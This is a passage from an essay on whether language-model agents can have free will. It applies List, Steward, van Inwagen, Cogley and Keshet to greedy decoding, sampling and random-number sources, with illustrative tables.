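Only one act is possible given any complete row, but both are possible given only that the agent wants to settle the complaint and has understood the request. List concludes that a system can be deterministic at the lower level and indeterministic at the level of agency, and that only the higher level matters for free will.

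Decoding matters again if we include the exact wording of the message in the macrostate, because the two greedy rows in the table then no longer share one. The greedy agent has a single possible act for each message, small rounding differences aside, while the sampling agent still has two. So whether greedy decoding removes alternatives depends on how finely we describe the situation. List would answer that we should use whatever description best explains the system as an agent. We don't ordinarily explain a clerk's decisions by the order of the words in a request, so there is a case for leaving word order out, but it has to be argued on explanatory grounds.

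An obvious objection is that these possibilities only reflect our ignorance. When a coin has landed under a cup, we say that it may be heads, even though the result is already fixed. Similarly, someone who knows that the support agent wants to settle the complaint, but doesn't know the seed, says that the agent may escalate the case. Someone who does know the seed can see that it won't.

List's reply is that the possibilities belong to the level of description and would remain if the observer knew more. Someone who learns the microstate has moved to a different level, and what is true there doesn't change what is true at the level of agents, where our best theories describe people as facing options. He thinks we should believe in what our best theories require. The success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity is real, and he treats agency the same way.

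This is a decent answer to the charge that talk of options merely reflects our ignorance. Economists would still describe shoppers as choosing even if they had complete scans of the shoppers' brains. It is less convincing as an answer to whether the agent could have escalated *this* case. The agent is always in a particular microstate, which gives one act a probability of 1 and every other act a probability of 0. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, uses a probabilistic model to argue, from assumptions List accepts, that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agents. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List's possibilities are only hypothetical, like those of the compatibilists he wanted to improve on.

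Philosophical Disquisitions raises a further problem, about control, for people who require alternatives under exactly the same conditions. If the agent's psychology is the same in both futures, nothing in that psychology can make the difference between them. The problem also applies to List's macrostates. In the table, word order or the seed determines the act, and neither is a reason for escalating a complaint. The agent's aim explains why it did something about the refund, but not why it did one thing rather than the other. This is why List needs the condition of causal control, which a system could fail to meet even if it had plenty of alternatives at the level of agency.

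McCarthy and List also disagree about chess programs. McCarthy credits them with free will because of how they are built. List withholds it from a simple one because he requires an explanation in terms of agency to be better than the alternatives, and we can explain a simple program just as well without treating it as an agent. Neither verdict depends on whether the program has a random element.

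### Two applications to language models

In 2025, Frank Martela, a philosopher and psychology researcher at Aalto University in Finland, applied List's conditions to two agents built on language models. One was Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft, and the other was Spitenik, a fictional assassination drone. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that he found both had goals, made genuine choices and controlled their actions.

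A fictional drone can help a philosopher work out what a concept covers, but it isn't evidence about real machines. Martela's result is best read as the conditional claim that if free will is what List and Dennett say it is, and if the best way to explain an agent is to treat it as having goals and options, then the agent has free will in that sense. Someone who rejects the definition won't be persuaded, and someone who accepts it still has to show that goals best explain what the particular agent does.

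In *Moral Agency in Silico*, Morgan Porter used temperature zero as the test case for free will in a deterministic system. Porter gave four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, a dilemma about a self-driving car that must sacrifice either its passenger or two pedestrians. Each model rated each outcome from −100 to +100 and chose one. Porter then made the passenger the model's own mother, raised the number of pedestrians until the model said it would change its decision, and added friends who watched and judged. Porter also asked each model to review its decisions, look for inconsistencies and describe any cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their values.

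Porter concluded that the models deliberated and adjusted their choices to new information, and so displayed the features of compatibilist free will. The study illustrates that a system at temperature zero can give different answers when given different reasons. This was already clear, because a deterministic system, such as a pocket calculator, can return different outputs for different inputs.

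The study can't establish much beyond that. Porter's hypothesis would have failed only if the models' decisions had stayed the same throughout, which was unlikely for systems trained on human writing, including a lot about trolley problems. The prompts also asked for the behaviour that was then counted as evidence. A model told to find inconsistencies and report inner conflict will usually produce text about both, even when the dilemma is about sacrificing a mother it doesn't have. And although the study is about determinism, it had no comparison group. Porter mentions higher temperatures as something to explore later, so we can't tell from these results whether random sampling would have made the models more or less responsive to reasons.

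### Goals that someone else designed

Porter also considers whether a model's values are its own, given that people put them there. Porter borrows Dennett's answer that an agent's values needn't be less authentic because of where they came from, if the agent can reason and act on them coherently. Proponents of the *manipulation argument* dispute this.

Derk Pereboom presented a well-known version in 2001. A man called Plum murders someone for selfish reasons, after deliberating in a way that meets all the usual compatibilist conditions. In the first of four cases, neuroscientists control his mental states from moment to moment. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly. In the third, a strict upbringing made him reason that way. In the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Most people don't hold Plum responsible in the first case.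 Pereboom argues that no difference between one case and the next is big enough to make him responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth either.

Alfred Mele's 2006 version has a goddess who knows everything about a deterministic world. She assembles a human zygote atom by atom so that the resulting man, Ernie, will perform a particular act thirty years later. Ernie grows up normally and performs the act for what look like his own reasons. If her plan means he isn't responsible, it is hard to say why an identical man whose zygote formed without her would be.

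Some compatibilists accept that Ernie is responsible, and say that our reluctance to say so comes from thinking about the goddess instead of about him. Others look for a relevant difference between manipulation and ordinary causes. Fischer and Ravizza, for example, require that the process be the agent's own, acquired through a suitable history. This requirement works fairly well for the neuroscientist case but poorly for Ernie's, because he has an ordinary human history from birth onwards.

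Developers of language models are in some ways like the neuroscientists in the second case. They choose training to give a model dispositions that produce the behaviour they want. They have nothing like the goddess's foresight, and a deployed agent will do many things they never imagined. But Pereboom would say that foresight isn't essential, because nobody foresees anything in his fourth case and Plum is still not responsible. Random sampling would make the developers less sure of what the agent will do next, but it wouldn't give the agent any say in what it aims at.

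Pereboom's argument doesn't threaten the claim that the agent has goals, because it requires the manipulated agent to have them. Plum kills in order to gain something. If the neuroscientists had left him with no aims, he wouldn't meet the compatibilist conditions, and the example wouldn't count against compatibilism. Some critics objected that Plum isn't an agent in the first case, because the neuroscientists control him moment by moment. Pereboom later revised the case so that they intervene only to strengthen Plum's selfish reasoning, and Plum still does the reasoning himself.

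Something designed for a purpose can still have goals of its own. Breeders selected a sheepdog's ancestors for herding, and their purposes explain why such dogs exist. But when a ewe breaks away to the left and the dog runs left to head her off, the dog's own goal explains why it runs left. A remote-controlled car, by contrast, turns left because the person holding the controls wants it to. An agent built on a language model is like the car if a person picks each of its commands, and more like the dog if it adjusts its own commands when the situation changes. Both cases are possible whether decoding is deterministic or random.

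Being able to choose doesn't by itself make a system responsible, and several of List's critics think he has made it too easy to confuse the two. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) separates functional autonomy from a robust free will that could ground responsibility. On this view, robust free will requires the capacity to revise one's ultimate ends in light of what one values. That capacity requires consciousness, which no present AI system has. The paper warns that without this distinction, companies could escape blame by pointing to their systems' agency. The worry is plausible, since Neuroscience News summarised Martela's work as implying that accountability may shift from developers to AI agents.

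List doesn't draw that conclusion. He says responsibility also requires a capacity for moral thought, which animals arguably lack even though they have free will in his sense. McCarthy likewise treated praise and blame as an advanced matter that his simple theory left out, and he was unsure whether blaming a robot could ever be more than artificial. An owner who trains a dog to attack visitors is to blame for the bites, even though the dog wants to bite. Similarly, developers are no less to blame for what their agent does if the goal it pursues is really its own.

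## Does agency itself require an open future?

Helen Steward argues that nothing determined in advance is an action. If determinism were true, on her view, a dog's jaws might close on someone's leg, but the dog wouldn't be *doing* anything. Most arguments about determinism presuppose that a dog in a deterministic world could still want to bite, and are only about whether anyone there could be free or deserve blame. Steward rejects that presupposition, and if she is right, determinism threatens goals as well as freedom.

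### To act is to settle something

Steward (2012), in *The Metaphysical Presuppositions of Moral Responsibility*, calls this view agency incompatibilism. Her argument has four steps:

1. Whenever something acts, it settles some matter at that moment, such as exactly when and how a part of its body moves.
2. Nothing can settle a matter that is already settled.
3. If determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature have already settled every matter.
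4. So if determinism is true, nothing ever acts.

The argument depends mostly on its first step. Someone can want to get out of bed, have every reason to, decide to, and still lie there. Steward thinks we all understand this because we think of an agent as having a *two-way power*, a power to do something or not do it, which it exercises at the time of acting. On this view, no earlier desire or decision makes the movement inevitable. In the interview *Free Will* (Steward and Law), she contrasts herself with the cup on her desk, which can't make things go one way when they could really have gone another. She accepts that the laws of physics apply to her, but thinks they constrain what she does without determining it.

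The argument extends to goals because Steward holds that desires need a subject, and that we credit something with desires because of how it acts. If nothing acts in a deterministic world, it is hard to see what in that world could want anything. A defender of goals could appeal to the undemanding sense, which requires only the pursuit of an outcome, but Steward could reply that "pursuit" already describes an action.

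Steward applies all this to animals because she is describing a way of thinking that appears in infancy, well before any theory of free will. Very young children see some things as moving themselves and as having bodies, wants and a point of view, and they see cats this way as readily as they do people. Steward also thinks including animals makes her view more scientifically respectable, because it would be suspicious if humans were the only large objects in nature to escape determinism, and less so if the power to act evolved gradually in many species.

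Steward requires an act to be open only under *some* description, however fine, so instinctive behaviour can still count as action. She grants that a bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to stop itself from stalking it, but the cat can still go round an obstacle on either side, move faster or slower, and pounce sooner or later. She says the same of a parent who can't help running into a burning house to save the children, but can go in by the front door or the back. These small alternatives wouldn't make anyone more or less to blame, and Steward doesn't claim that they would. She claims that they make the movement the agent's own.

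She doubts that anything other than an animal could be an agent. When a computer opens a program, she says, events in its parts fully explain what happens, so we don't need to mention the computer as a further cause. A language model would therefore fail her requirements both because it isn't an animal and because its behaviour is determined. Random decoding could affect only the second reason.

### Two senses of "settle"

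In *Agency and Incompatibilism*, Randolph Clarke is willing to count cows and spiders as agents, and accepts for the sake of argument that agents settle things. But he objects that "settle" has more than one sense. In Steward's sense, an action settles at a time whether something is so if the action is enough to make it so or to make it not so, and nothing earlier was enough for either. Determinism rules out settling in this sense.

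Suppose Clarke reads up on the Kennedy assassination and makes up his mind about whether Oswald acted alone. He settles what he believes at that point, since his mind wasn't made up before. This seems true even if conditions at the beginning of the universe guaranteed that he would come to that belief. The matter was always settled in the sense that those conditions guaranteed the outcome, but he still settled it in the sense of making up his mind. Similarly, when a graduate student asks how to arrange her studies and Clarke answers "It's up to you", he means that the rules leave the choice to her, not that determinism is false.

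Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, concedes that the word "settle" isn't enough to support the argument, even with "at that time" added. She argues that the structure of our concept of agency is an empirical question, and that developmental psychology and common intuitions suggest the concept includes her stronger sense of "settle". She doesn't think the evidence is conclusive.

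Steward's evidence from infants is weaker than she needs. An infant can distinguish things that move themselves from things that are pushed without having any view about whether the movements were inevitable. Even if our concept of agency did include openness, we might revise it. People once assumed that a solid table had no gaps, but they didn't conclude that tables aren't solid when physicists found that atoms are mostly empty space. Steward comes close to admitting this. In the 2012 paper, she says that if physicists ever proved determinism, she would have to withdraw the claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. Apparently, she wouldn't conclude that there had never been any agents. That suggests she is surer that animals such as cats are agents than that agency requires an open future.

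Sean Clancy's *A Strong Compatibilist Account of Settling* tries to give compatibilists a substantial notion of their own, based on how outcomes depend on an agent's mental states. Steward (2013), in *Responses*, finds fault with his version and puts together a better one on his behalf. On this definition, an agent settles a matter at a time if three conditions hold:

- The outcome would have been different if the agent's mental states at that time had been suitably different.
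- It doesn't depend in this way on anyone's later mental states.
- From then on, nothing can change it.

Steward still rejects the definition because she thinks an agent has nothing left to contribute if its states make a movement inevitable. A compatibilist will answer that the agent contributes by having those states and acting on them. Neither side has an argument here that the other must accept.

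### Does physics leave room for agents?

If Steward is right that agency needs an open future, then agents can exist only if physics leaves the future open. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell argues that it does, and that living things make use of this openness. In *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025), Potter, Ellis and Mitchell reject both determinism and the usual picture of indeterminism, which they call "determinism-plus-randomness". In that picture, events in the brain unfold mechanically, except that a quantum event occasionally tips a decision. They think this is unrealistic because brains are largely insensitive to single firings of single neurons.

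Potter and colleagues propose instead that all physical states are slightly indefinite. Describing a position with perfect precision would take infinitely many digits, and they argue that a finite region of space can't hold that much information. In a chaotic system, the missing digits eventually affect the outcome. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz once reran a simple weather simulation after cutting a few decimal places from its starting numbers, and the second run matched the first for a while before diverging completely. Restoring the digits makes a simulation repeat exactly, but they argue that real weather wouldn't repeat this way because at some point there are no further digits to restore. They think brains are chaotic in a similar way.

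The evidence for noise and chaos in brains is good, but the claim about missing digits is an interpretation of physics. No measurement could show that a digit is absent from nature rather than merely unknown, and some interpretations of quantum mechanics, such as many-worlds, are fully deterministic. Potter and colleagues are more interested in the next step. If many futures are always physically possible, they argue, the puzzle is how an organism gets enough control to bring about the future it wants, not where it finds freedom. On their view, low-level physics leaves some outcomes open, and the organisation of the whole animal settles them. In *Does Quantum Mechanics allow for Free Will?*, Goff quotes Mitchell as asking "What settles the matter?" and reports his answer that the organism does.

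Mitchell (2025), in *Undetermined*, compares deciding to a judge choosing a sentence. A country's laws and precedents aren't an algorithm that outputs the right sentence, because different things are relevant in each case and the judge has to weigh them afresh. He thinks people do the same in unfamiliar situations, and that deciding consists of this weighing. This is a plausible description of judgement, but it doesn't show that judgement must be undetermined. A language model also computes from the context how much weight to give each earlier word, using fixed arithmetic.

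*The Disutility of Indeterminism*, a critique of related work by Potter and Mitchell, makes a similar point about control. Potter and Mitchell hold that an organism gains control by constraining low-level indeterminism, so it isn't clear what the indeterminism adds. Mitchell would reply that if low-level physics settled every outcome, the organisation of the whole would have no causal role. That again assumes that a cause doesn't really count if something earlier guaranteed it, which compatibilists deny.

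### Noise and sampling as virtues

Two recent papers argue that randomness is good for language models, though they value different kinds of it.

Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues work on artificial life, the attempt to build systems with the properties of living things. One of their concerns is open-endedness, the capacity to keep producing novelty without limit. In *Indeterminism in Large Language Models*, they suggest that tiny rounding differences between runs, amplified by chaotic dynamics inside the network, may contribute to this capacity and even to some of the abilities of recent models.

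They also connect the noise with the problem of meaning, which is how anything could matter to a machine. One argument is that if initial conditions and laws fix all behaviour, meaning can't affect it. Another is that a program anyone can restart in exactly the same state has nothing to lose, whereas a living thing has to keep itself going. If a model's runs can't be repeated, they say, the model is "mortal" to some degree.

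Taylor and Dennett's point that an outcome can depend on something even when everything is determined counts against the first argument. For example, a support agent's actions can depend on what the customer's message means. The second argument overstates the importance of small variations. An operator can save the conversation, shut the server down, and continue tomorrow from the same text with the same weights. Nothing has died in this case, though the next sentence may come out differently.

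Karelin and colleagues offer no experiment linking the noise to better performance, but they point out that the two appeared at about the same time and that noise during training has made some robots more robust. They propose a sensible test: randomness plays no constructive role if removing it leaves the system's behaviour unaffected. In the reproducibility research, the gains and losses from rounding mostly cancelled out on the larger maths test, as one would expect if the noise played no constructive role.

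In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) defend deliberate sampling under the slogan "deterministic inference kills". They argue that looking at only one greedy answer hides a model's abilities, its uncertainty, and the rare dangerous outputs it might produce. They want a stable distribution, in which variation reflects the model's uncertainty and not the state of the server, so they don't want the rounding noise that Karelin and colleagues value.

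One of their experiments tested 17 models on four standard language-understanding tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive. They rewrote the questions in three ways that kept the right answer the same (paraphrases, small changes of wording, and rewrites meant to confuse), and calculated

R = (A₁ + A₂ + A₃) / 3A₀

where A₀ is accuracy on the original questions and A₁, A₂ and A₃ are accuracies on the rewrites. A model that does equally well on both has an R of 1. For Claude, R was 0.79–0.82 with greedy decoding and 0.85–0.91 with sampling, and most of the other models showed the same pattern.

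But the greedy model answered once, while the sampling model answered ten times and the experimenters took a majority vote. Voting can help even when nothing is left to chance, since the same vote with ten recorded seeds would be perfectly repeatable. Suppose a model can reason about a question in three ways that diverge at the first token. The most likely, with a probability of 0.4, leads to the wrong answer, and the other two, at 0.3 each, lead to the right one. Greedy decoding gets the question wrong every time, but on average six samples in ten will get it right. If a model instead replies with a single letter and no reasoning, the vote should tend towards the letter that greedy decoding picks, so sampling wouldn't explain a higher score. The experiment is about capability and how to measure it. It doesn't bear on whether the model is an agent, and Joshi and colleagues don't say that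 it does.

### Three sources of random numbers

Three copies of the support agent could all sample at temperature 1 and escalate about one case in five, but get their random numbers from different sources. The first uses a seeded generator, the second uses tiny irregularities in the timing of the server's processors, and the third uses radioactive decay. Nobody could tell them apart by their outputs. The table shows whether each source meets each view's requirements, assuming for the compatibilist view that the agent has mental states.

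| What the view asks for | Seeded generator | Processor timing | Radioactive decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spread of outputs (Joshi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Runs that can't be repeated (Karelin and colleagues) | No | Yes | Yes |
| An open future under the system's control (Potter and colleagues) | No | No | No |
| The agent's states settle the act (compatibilist definition) | Yes | Only if the timing is determined | No |
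| The agent settles what nothing earlier had settled (Steward) | No | No | No |

Karelin and colleagues' own test casts doubt on the two passes in their row. Replacing the radioactive source with a seeded generator removes the intrinsic randomness but doesn't change the agent's pattern of behaviour, so by that test the physical randomness contributed nothing constructive.

For Potter and colleagues, the radioactive source is a clear case of determinism-plus-randomness, because it adds chance at one point in a machine whose engineers have tried to suppress chance everywhere else. Timing noise is more widespread, but the agent does nothing to control it either.

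In the compatibilist row, a repeatable decoder is better placed to count as an agent than a truly random one, contrary to the usual intuition. With radioactive decay, the agent's states fix only the odds, and whether it escalates this particular case stays open until the atom decays. The third condition in the definition therefore fails, as Steward intended it to when an outcome depends on a later chance event. Greedy decoding involves no such event.

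On Steward's own view, the seeded generator doesn't leave the outcome open, because the seed has already settled the draw. Radioactive decay does leave it open, but she uses the similar example of an atom emitting a particle to show that something can be unsettled without any agent being involved. Here the decay, rather than the agent, settles whether the agent escalates. This also applies to smaller choices. An agent that always looks up the order but varies its wording resembles the cat that must stalk the mouse but can choose its route, except that the random draw determines the wording.

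A cat's neurons are noisy too, so someone might ask why their noise should belong to the cat if the generator's doesn't belong to the agent. Steward would answer by appealing to coordination. When she types a sentence, her fingers, eyes, balance and knowledge of English have to work together at the right moments, and she thinks only the activity of the whole animal explains why they do. Nothing comparable governs the generator, which supplies its next number whatever the agent is trying to achieve.

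Engineers could tie the randomness more closely to the agent's aims, for instance by having the agent draw several plans at random and keep the one that best served the customer. But the selection could be entirely deterministic, and if it were, Steward would say that the agent still hadn't acted.

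## If the output is drawn at random, is it the system's choice?

If a sampler takes its random numbers from something undetermined, the system really has more than one possible output. Libertarians about free will, who believe that people have it and that determinism would rule it out, might see this as an improvement on greedy decoding. But in 2000 the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, himself a libertarian, published an argument that chance threatens free will too.

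### Alice and the thousand replays

Van Inwagen imagines that Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, and that she tells the truth. He assumes that her choice was free and therefore, as libertarians require, undetermined. God then returns the universe to its exact state one minute before she spoke and lets events run forward again, a thousand times. In the passage that Babakhanian (2024) quotes in *Thomist Libertarianism is Committed to Mysterianism*, Alice tells the truth 493 times and lies 508 times, counting the original occasion.

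By then, anyone watching would regard the next replay as a matter of chance. If our welfare depended on Alice's honesty, we would just be lucky when she told the truth. The original occasion was no different, so its outcome was also a matter of chance, and it is hard to see how Alice could have controlled it. Van Inwagen still thinks that people obviously have free will, but he also thinks that nobody has answered the argument, so he calls free will a mystery.

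An engineer can approximate van Inwagen's replays by sending a language model the same prompt 1,001 times, although the seed changes between runs. In the replays, God would restore the seed along with everything else, so the model's answers would vary only if the draws came from an undetermined source such as radioactive decay.

Even with such a source, a model's odds are available before it does anything, whereas van Inwagen's observers have to infer Alice's odds from what she does. If "yes" is the truth and "no" is a lie, the softmax formula gives the probability of each. For longer answers, the probability of telling the truth is the sum of the probabilities of all the truthful texts. There are too many to add up, so people estimate the total by sampling, but the model and its settings still determine it in advance.

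### Replies that need the odds to be unknown

Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, reconstructs van Inwagen's argument in three claims:

1. With enough replays, the ratio of lies to truths would almost certainly settle on a definite number.
2. If it would, each act had a definite objective probability before Alice chose.
3. An act that has a definite objective probability beforehand isn't free.

Most critics dispute the claim that such an act can't be free. Buchak instead asks why the ratio should settle. Alice might lie in the first replay, tell the truth in the next 9, lie in the next 90, tell the truth in the next 900, and so on. The proportion of lies would then swing between about 1/11 and 10/11 forever. Van Inwagen seems to rely on the law of large numbers, under which the results of repeated trials tend towards the underlying probability. But the law applies only if there is an underlying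 probability, which is what he was trying to establish. A libertarian can therefore say that free acts, unlike coin tosses, have no definite probability.

Pruss (2022) argues that a settled ratio across the replays can't be evidence against Alice's control, because the other possible results are either neutral or count against her control, and the possible results of an experiment can't all count against the same claim.

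Neither reply works for a language model. Buchak's reply requires that no known mechanism sets the odds of Alice's acts, but a sampler is such a mechanism. Pruss's reply fails because someone who has already read the odds off the model learns nothing from watching the ratio settle at the value those odds predict.

### Control when the odds are known

Schlosser, in *Reasons, causes, and chance-incompatibilism*, thinks that Buchak's reply achieves little even for people. Free agents must be able to act for reasons, and stronger reasons should generally have more influence on what they do. Schlosser can't see how a reason could influence an undetermined choice except by making one option more or less likely. If so, the options have probabilities before the choice, even if these are too vague to state as exact numbers, and the worry about chance returns. Sampling fits this description well, because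 a reason added to the prompt can affect the output only by changing the scores and, through them, the probabilities.

Schlosser accepts that Alice has some control if her reasons raise the probability of a lie to 0.7 and then cause her to lie, because she is then acting under the influence of reasons. But she seems to lack control over which of the open options she takes, and Schlosser thinks free will requires that as well. Some libertarians say she has this further control because she herself, and not merely some event in her mind, causes the choice. Schlosser accepts that such a power would solve the problem, but objects that its defenders stipulate it without explaining it. It wouldn't give a language model this control in any case, because the scores and the random draw already determine the output.

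*Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism* (Cogley, 2015) recounts a different reply by Christopher Franklin, who thinks the replays are just a colourful way of describing an undetermined choice. Like Taylor and Dennett, Franklin judges what someone is able to do by what they do in a range of similar possible worlds. Alice lies in many of these worlds and tells the truth in many others, so she was able to do either, whether or not anyone knows her odds. A sampling model can pass the same test, but so can a die, which lands on six in many similar worlds. Franklin's reply shows that chance needn't take an ability away, but Cogley credits Schlosser with the objection that it doesn't show Alice controls which ability she uses.

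Cogley himself holds that an agent's control depends on how well its pattern of choices across replays fits its commitments. In his example, three people hurrying to business meetings each come across an assault and stop to help the victim. Anne is torn because she thinks she has about as much reason to go to her meeting as to help, and she helps in half of her replays. Jan is sure that she ought to help and has resolved to do so in such cases, but she also helps in only half. Stan shares Jan's conviction and helps in 978 replays out of 1,000. Anne and Jan have the same odds of helping, but only Jan's control is defective, because we should expect an even split from someone who is evenly torn.

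This account survives when the odds are known, and knowing them makes it easier to apply. A model would resemble Jan if it nearly always said that it ought to help, but helped in only half of its runs when it had to act. (What a model says it ought to do is more output, and may be poor evidence of any commitment. The same is sometimes true of people.)

### Near-certain choices and near-ties

On Cogley's account, the decoding setting can affect a system's control, because changing the temperature changes the odds without changing the scores. Suppose a system has two options, each a single token. The table shows how often it takes the higher-scoring option, first when that option is as likely as Stan's helping and then when the two options are nearly tied.

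| Decoding | Near-certain choice | Near-tie |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 100% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 99.9% | 52% |
| Temperature 1 | 97.8% | 51% |
| Temperature 2 | 87.0% | 50.5% |

At temperature 2, a system that started out like Stan would walk past the victim in 13% of runs instead of 2%. If its commitment to helping is unchanged, its behaviour fits that commitment less well, and the operator has made it a little more like Jan by changing the temperature.

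In the near-tie case, temperature hardly matters as long as the system samples, but greedy decoding always picks the 51% option. On Cogley's account, this is a poor fit because a torn agent's behaviour should vary. That seems harsh, since a torn person still has to do something, and someone who always breaks ties the same way isn't weak-willed.

Switching from greedy decoding to sampling at temperature 1 therefore changes behaviour most when the options have similar scores. Stan's commitment to helping victims explains why he stops. Anne's concern for the victim explains why she considers stopping, but not why she stops instead of going to her meeting, since her ambition is just as strong. Similarly, when a system's options are nearly tied, its goals do less to explain which one it picks, whether a random draw or a tiny lead in the scores decides it.

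### Does the draw make the choice?

A more direct objection to crediting a sampling system with a choice is that the model only sets the odds, and the random draw determines the output. Mackie (2018), in *Compatibilism, Indeterminism, and Chance*, discusses an example of van Inwagen's that is very close to sampling. Jane is agonising over whether to admit to John that she lied to him. A pulse in her brain is approaching a fork, and she will confess if it goes left and stay silent if it goes right. Nothing determines which way it goes, and Jane can't steer it, because then its path would no longer be undetermined. Sampling is openly random by design, and Shabo argues in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery* that libertarians have no plausible way to distinguish undetermined actions from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody counts as exercises of free will.

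Suppose a model tells the truth in 49% of runs, much as Alice does. Someone then adds a reason for honesty to the prompt, such as that the listener will use the answer to decide what dose of a medicine to take. The model now tells the truth in 95% of runs, and in 49% again when the reason is removed. A fair coin assigned to the same decision would stay at 50% with or without the reason.

We can also hold the random draw fixed and change only whether the reason is present. Suppose the sampler draws a number between 0 and 1, and the system tells the truth if that number is below a cutoff. The cutoff is 0.49 without the reason and 0.95 with it, so a draw of 0.7 leads to truth-telling only when the reason is present.

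| Draw | Without the reason | With the reason | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.49 | Truth | Truth | 49% |
| 0.49 to 0.95 | Lie | Truth | 46% |
| Above 0.95 | Lie | Lie | 5% |

With a draw of 0.70, the model lies if it hasn't been given the reason and tells the truth if it has. The draw is the same both times, so the difference comes from the prompt. If we hold the prompt fixed and change the draw, any difference comes from the draw. The outcome depends on both, so it is a mistake to attribute the choice to the draw alone.

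This test doesn't show that the model understands the reason. A crude program that made honesty more likely whenever the word "medicine" appeared would produce the same figures. To rule that out, a tester would have to express the reason without that word, and also use the word where it gives no reason for honesty. But a coin fails even the simple test, so comparing sampling to a coin toss is misleading.

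Some kinds of randomness take the choice away from a system. Cogley describes a thought experiment by John Martin Fischer in which a machine does nothing half the time, and otherwise stimulates a woman's brain so that she doesn't choose to raise her hand. Fischer thinks she is still responsible when the machine does nothing and she raises it. Cogley replies that this case differs from van Inwagen's, because the machine pre-empts her choice when it operates, whereas the agent in van Inwagen's replays chooses differently. A decoder would work like Fischer's machine if it ignored the model's scores in half of all runs and output a lie each time. The model could then tell the truth in at most half of all runs, however strong its reasons for honesty, and it would be fair to blame the decoder for most of the lies. An ordinary sampler is different because the model's scores set the odds of every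 token it can pick.

The sampler is separate software from the model, whereas Jane's pulse is at least in her own brain. But a greedy decoder is separate software too, so this doesn't set sampling apart from greedy decoding. A model without a decoder produces only lists of scores, and never looks up an order or tells anyone anything. We therefore have to include the decoder in the agent if we want to know what the *agent* is trying to do.

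None of this gives the system control over how an undetermined draw comes out, and for Steward that lack of control would be enough to show that the system doesn't act. Mackie suggests that compatibilists needn't require such control. Most of them don't claim to know that determinism is true, so they should allow that undetermined acts can be free. Jane has good reasons both to confess and to stay silent. If nobody has coerced or manipulated her, compatibilists can say that she acts freely whichever way the pulse goes, despite the chance involved. By the same reasoning, if a system's aims make two actions sensible, it can be pursuing those aims whichever one the draw selects.

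### Keshet's case against choice

In a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Keshet offers a broader argument that sampling isn't choosing:

1. Moral responsibility requires *commitment-bearing agency*, in which acts express commitments that the agent can answer for.
2. Such agency requires *intrinsic intentionality* and the capacity to take one's actions as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
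4. Language models have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the capacity to take actions as their own, and so lack free will.
5. Therefore language models are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Keshet supports the opening premise by pointing out that a person who deliberately deceives someone can be blamed for it, while a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure normally can't. The next premise uses *intentionality* in its technical sense of being about something, which is different from intent. When a woman sees a dog in a yard and thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought has *intrinsic* intentionality because it is about the dog whether or not anyone interprets it. If there is no dog, she is mistaken. Keshet's thermometer has only *derived* intentionality, which comes from the people who read it, and a faulty one is malfunctioning, not mistaken. Keshet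 argues that commitment requires the intrinsic kind, since a person who intends to keep a promise understands what she has committed herself to and can tell whether she has done it.

Keshet's argument depends mostly on the claim that language models lack intrinsic intentionality. He points out that training teaches a model which words tend to follow which, and doesn't directly teach meaning or truth. He also relies on John Searle's 1980 argument that manipulating symbols according to rules isn't enough for understanding, and Stevan Harnad's 1990 argument that symbols defined only by other symbols have no meaning of their own. Keshet extends the claim to models that also process images, because they still rely heavily on text and often describe things that aren't in the picture. He says that a model doesn't take actions as its own either, because it has no unified point of view from which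 to endorse or disown an output.

Keshet mentions sampling twice while defending the claim that models lack free will. He first says that variation between runs reflects random selection from learned probabilities, not the system weighing alternatives or committing itself to one. Later he says that sampling "further underscores" a model's failure to own its outputs. Without both passages, the argument would still have its five steps and nearly all the support for them, so it also covers greedy decoding. The remarks on sampling do rightly block the inference that a system chooses its outputs because they vary, since a die's results vary too.

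What training rewards doesn't determine what it produces. Evolution, for example, rewarded reproduction but produced animals that can see dogs. Keshet also says that sampling plays no part in training, but that is true only of the early stage, when a model learns to predict existing text. Developers now usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model samples its own answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. This weakens the claim that a model only ever imitates text, though it doesn't prove that the model means anything by its answers. The arguments from Searle and Harnad are more serious, and philosophers have disputed them for decades.

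An appendix answers four objections. The first comes from Daniel Dennett's view that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behavior well enough. Keshet replies that successful prediction doesn't make a belief meaningful to the system itself. This states the disagreement fairly, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that having beliefs involves more than being predictable in this way.

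The next objection is functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of its causal role, not because of what it is made of. Keshet replies that matching a person's inputs and outputs doesn't give a system states that mean something to it. But functionalists care about the causal roles of *internal* states, and two systems with the same inputs and outputs can differ greatly inside. The reply works better against someone who judges minds by behaviour alone.

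Keshet tells compatibilists that he accepts their view of free will, but that statistical correlations, rather than responsiveness to reasons, govern a model's behaviour. Both could govern it. The model that became more honest when someone's medicine was at stake was following learned correlations, and those correlations might reflect the fact that such stakes are reasons for honesty. Keshet could answer that the model doesn't recognise them *as* reasons, which raises the question of intrinsic intentionality again.

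The last objection is that models produce good moral arguments. Keshet replies that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep promises, defend breaking them in another, and have no capacity to reconcile the two. Models do contradict themselves across conversations, but it would take an experiment to find out whether a model can reconcile two statements when shown both, and Keshet doesn't report one.

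### Reasons to randomise

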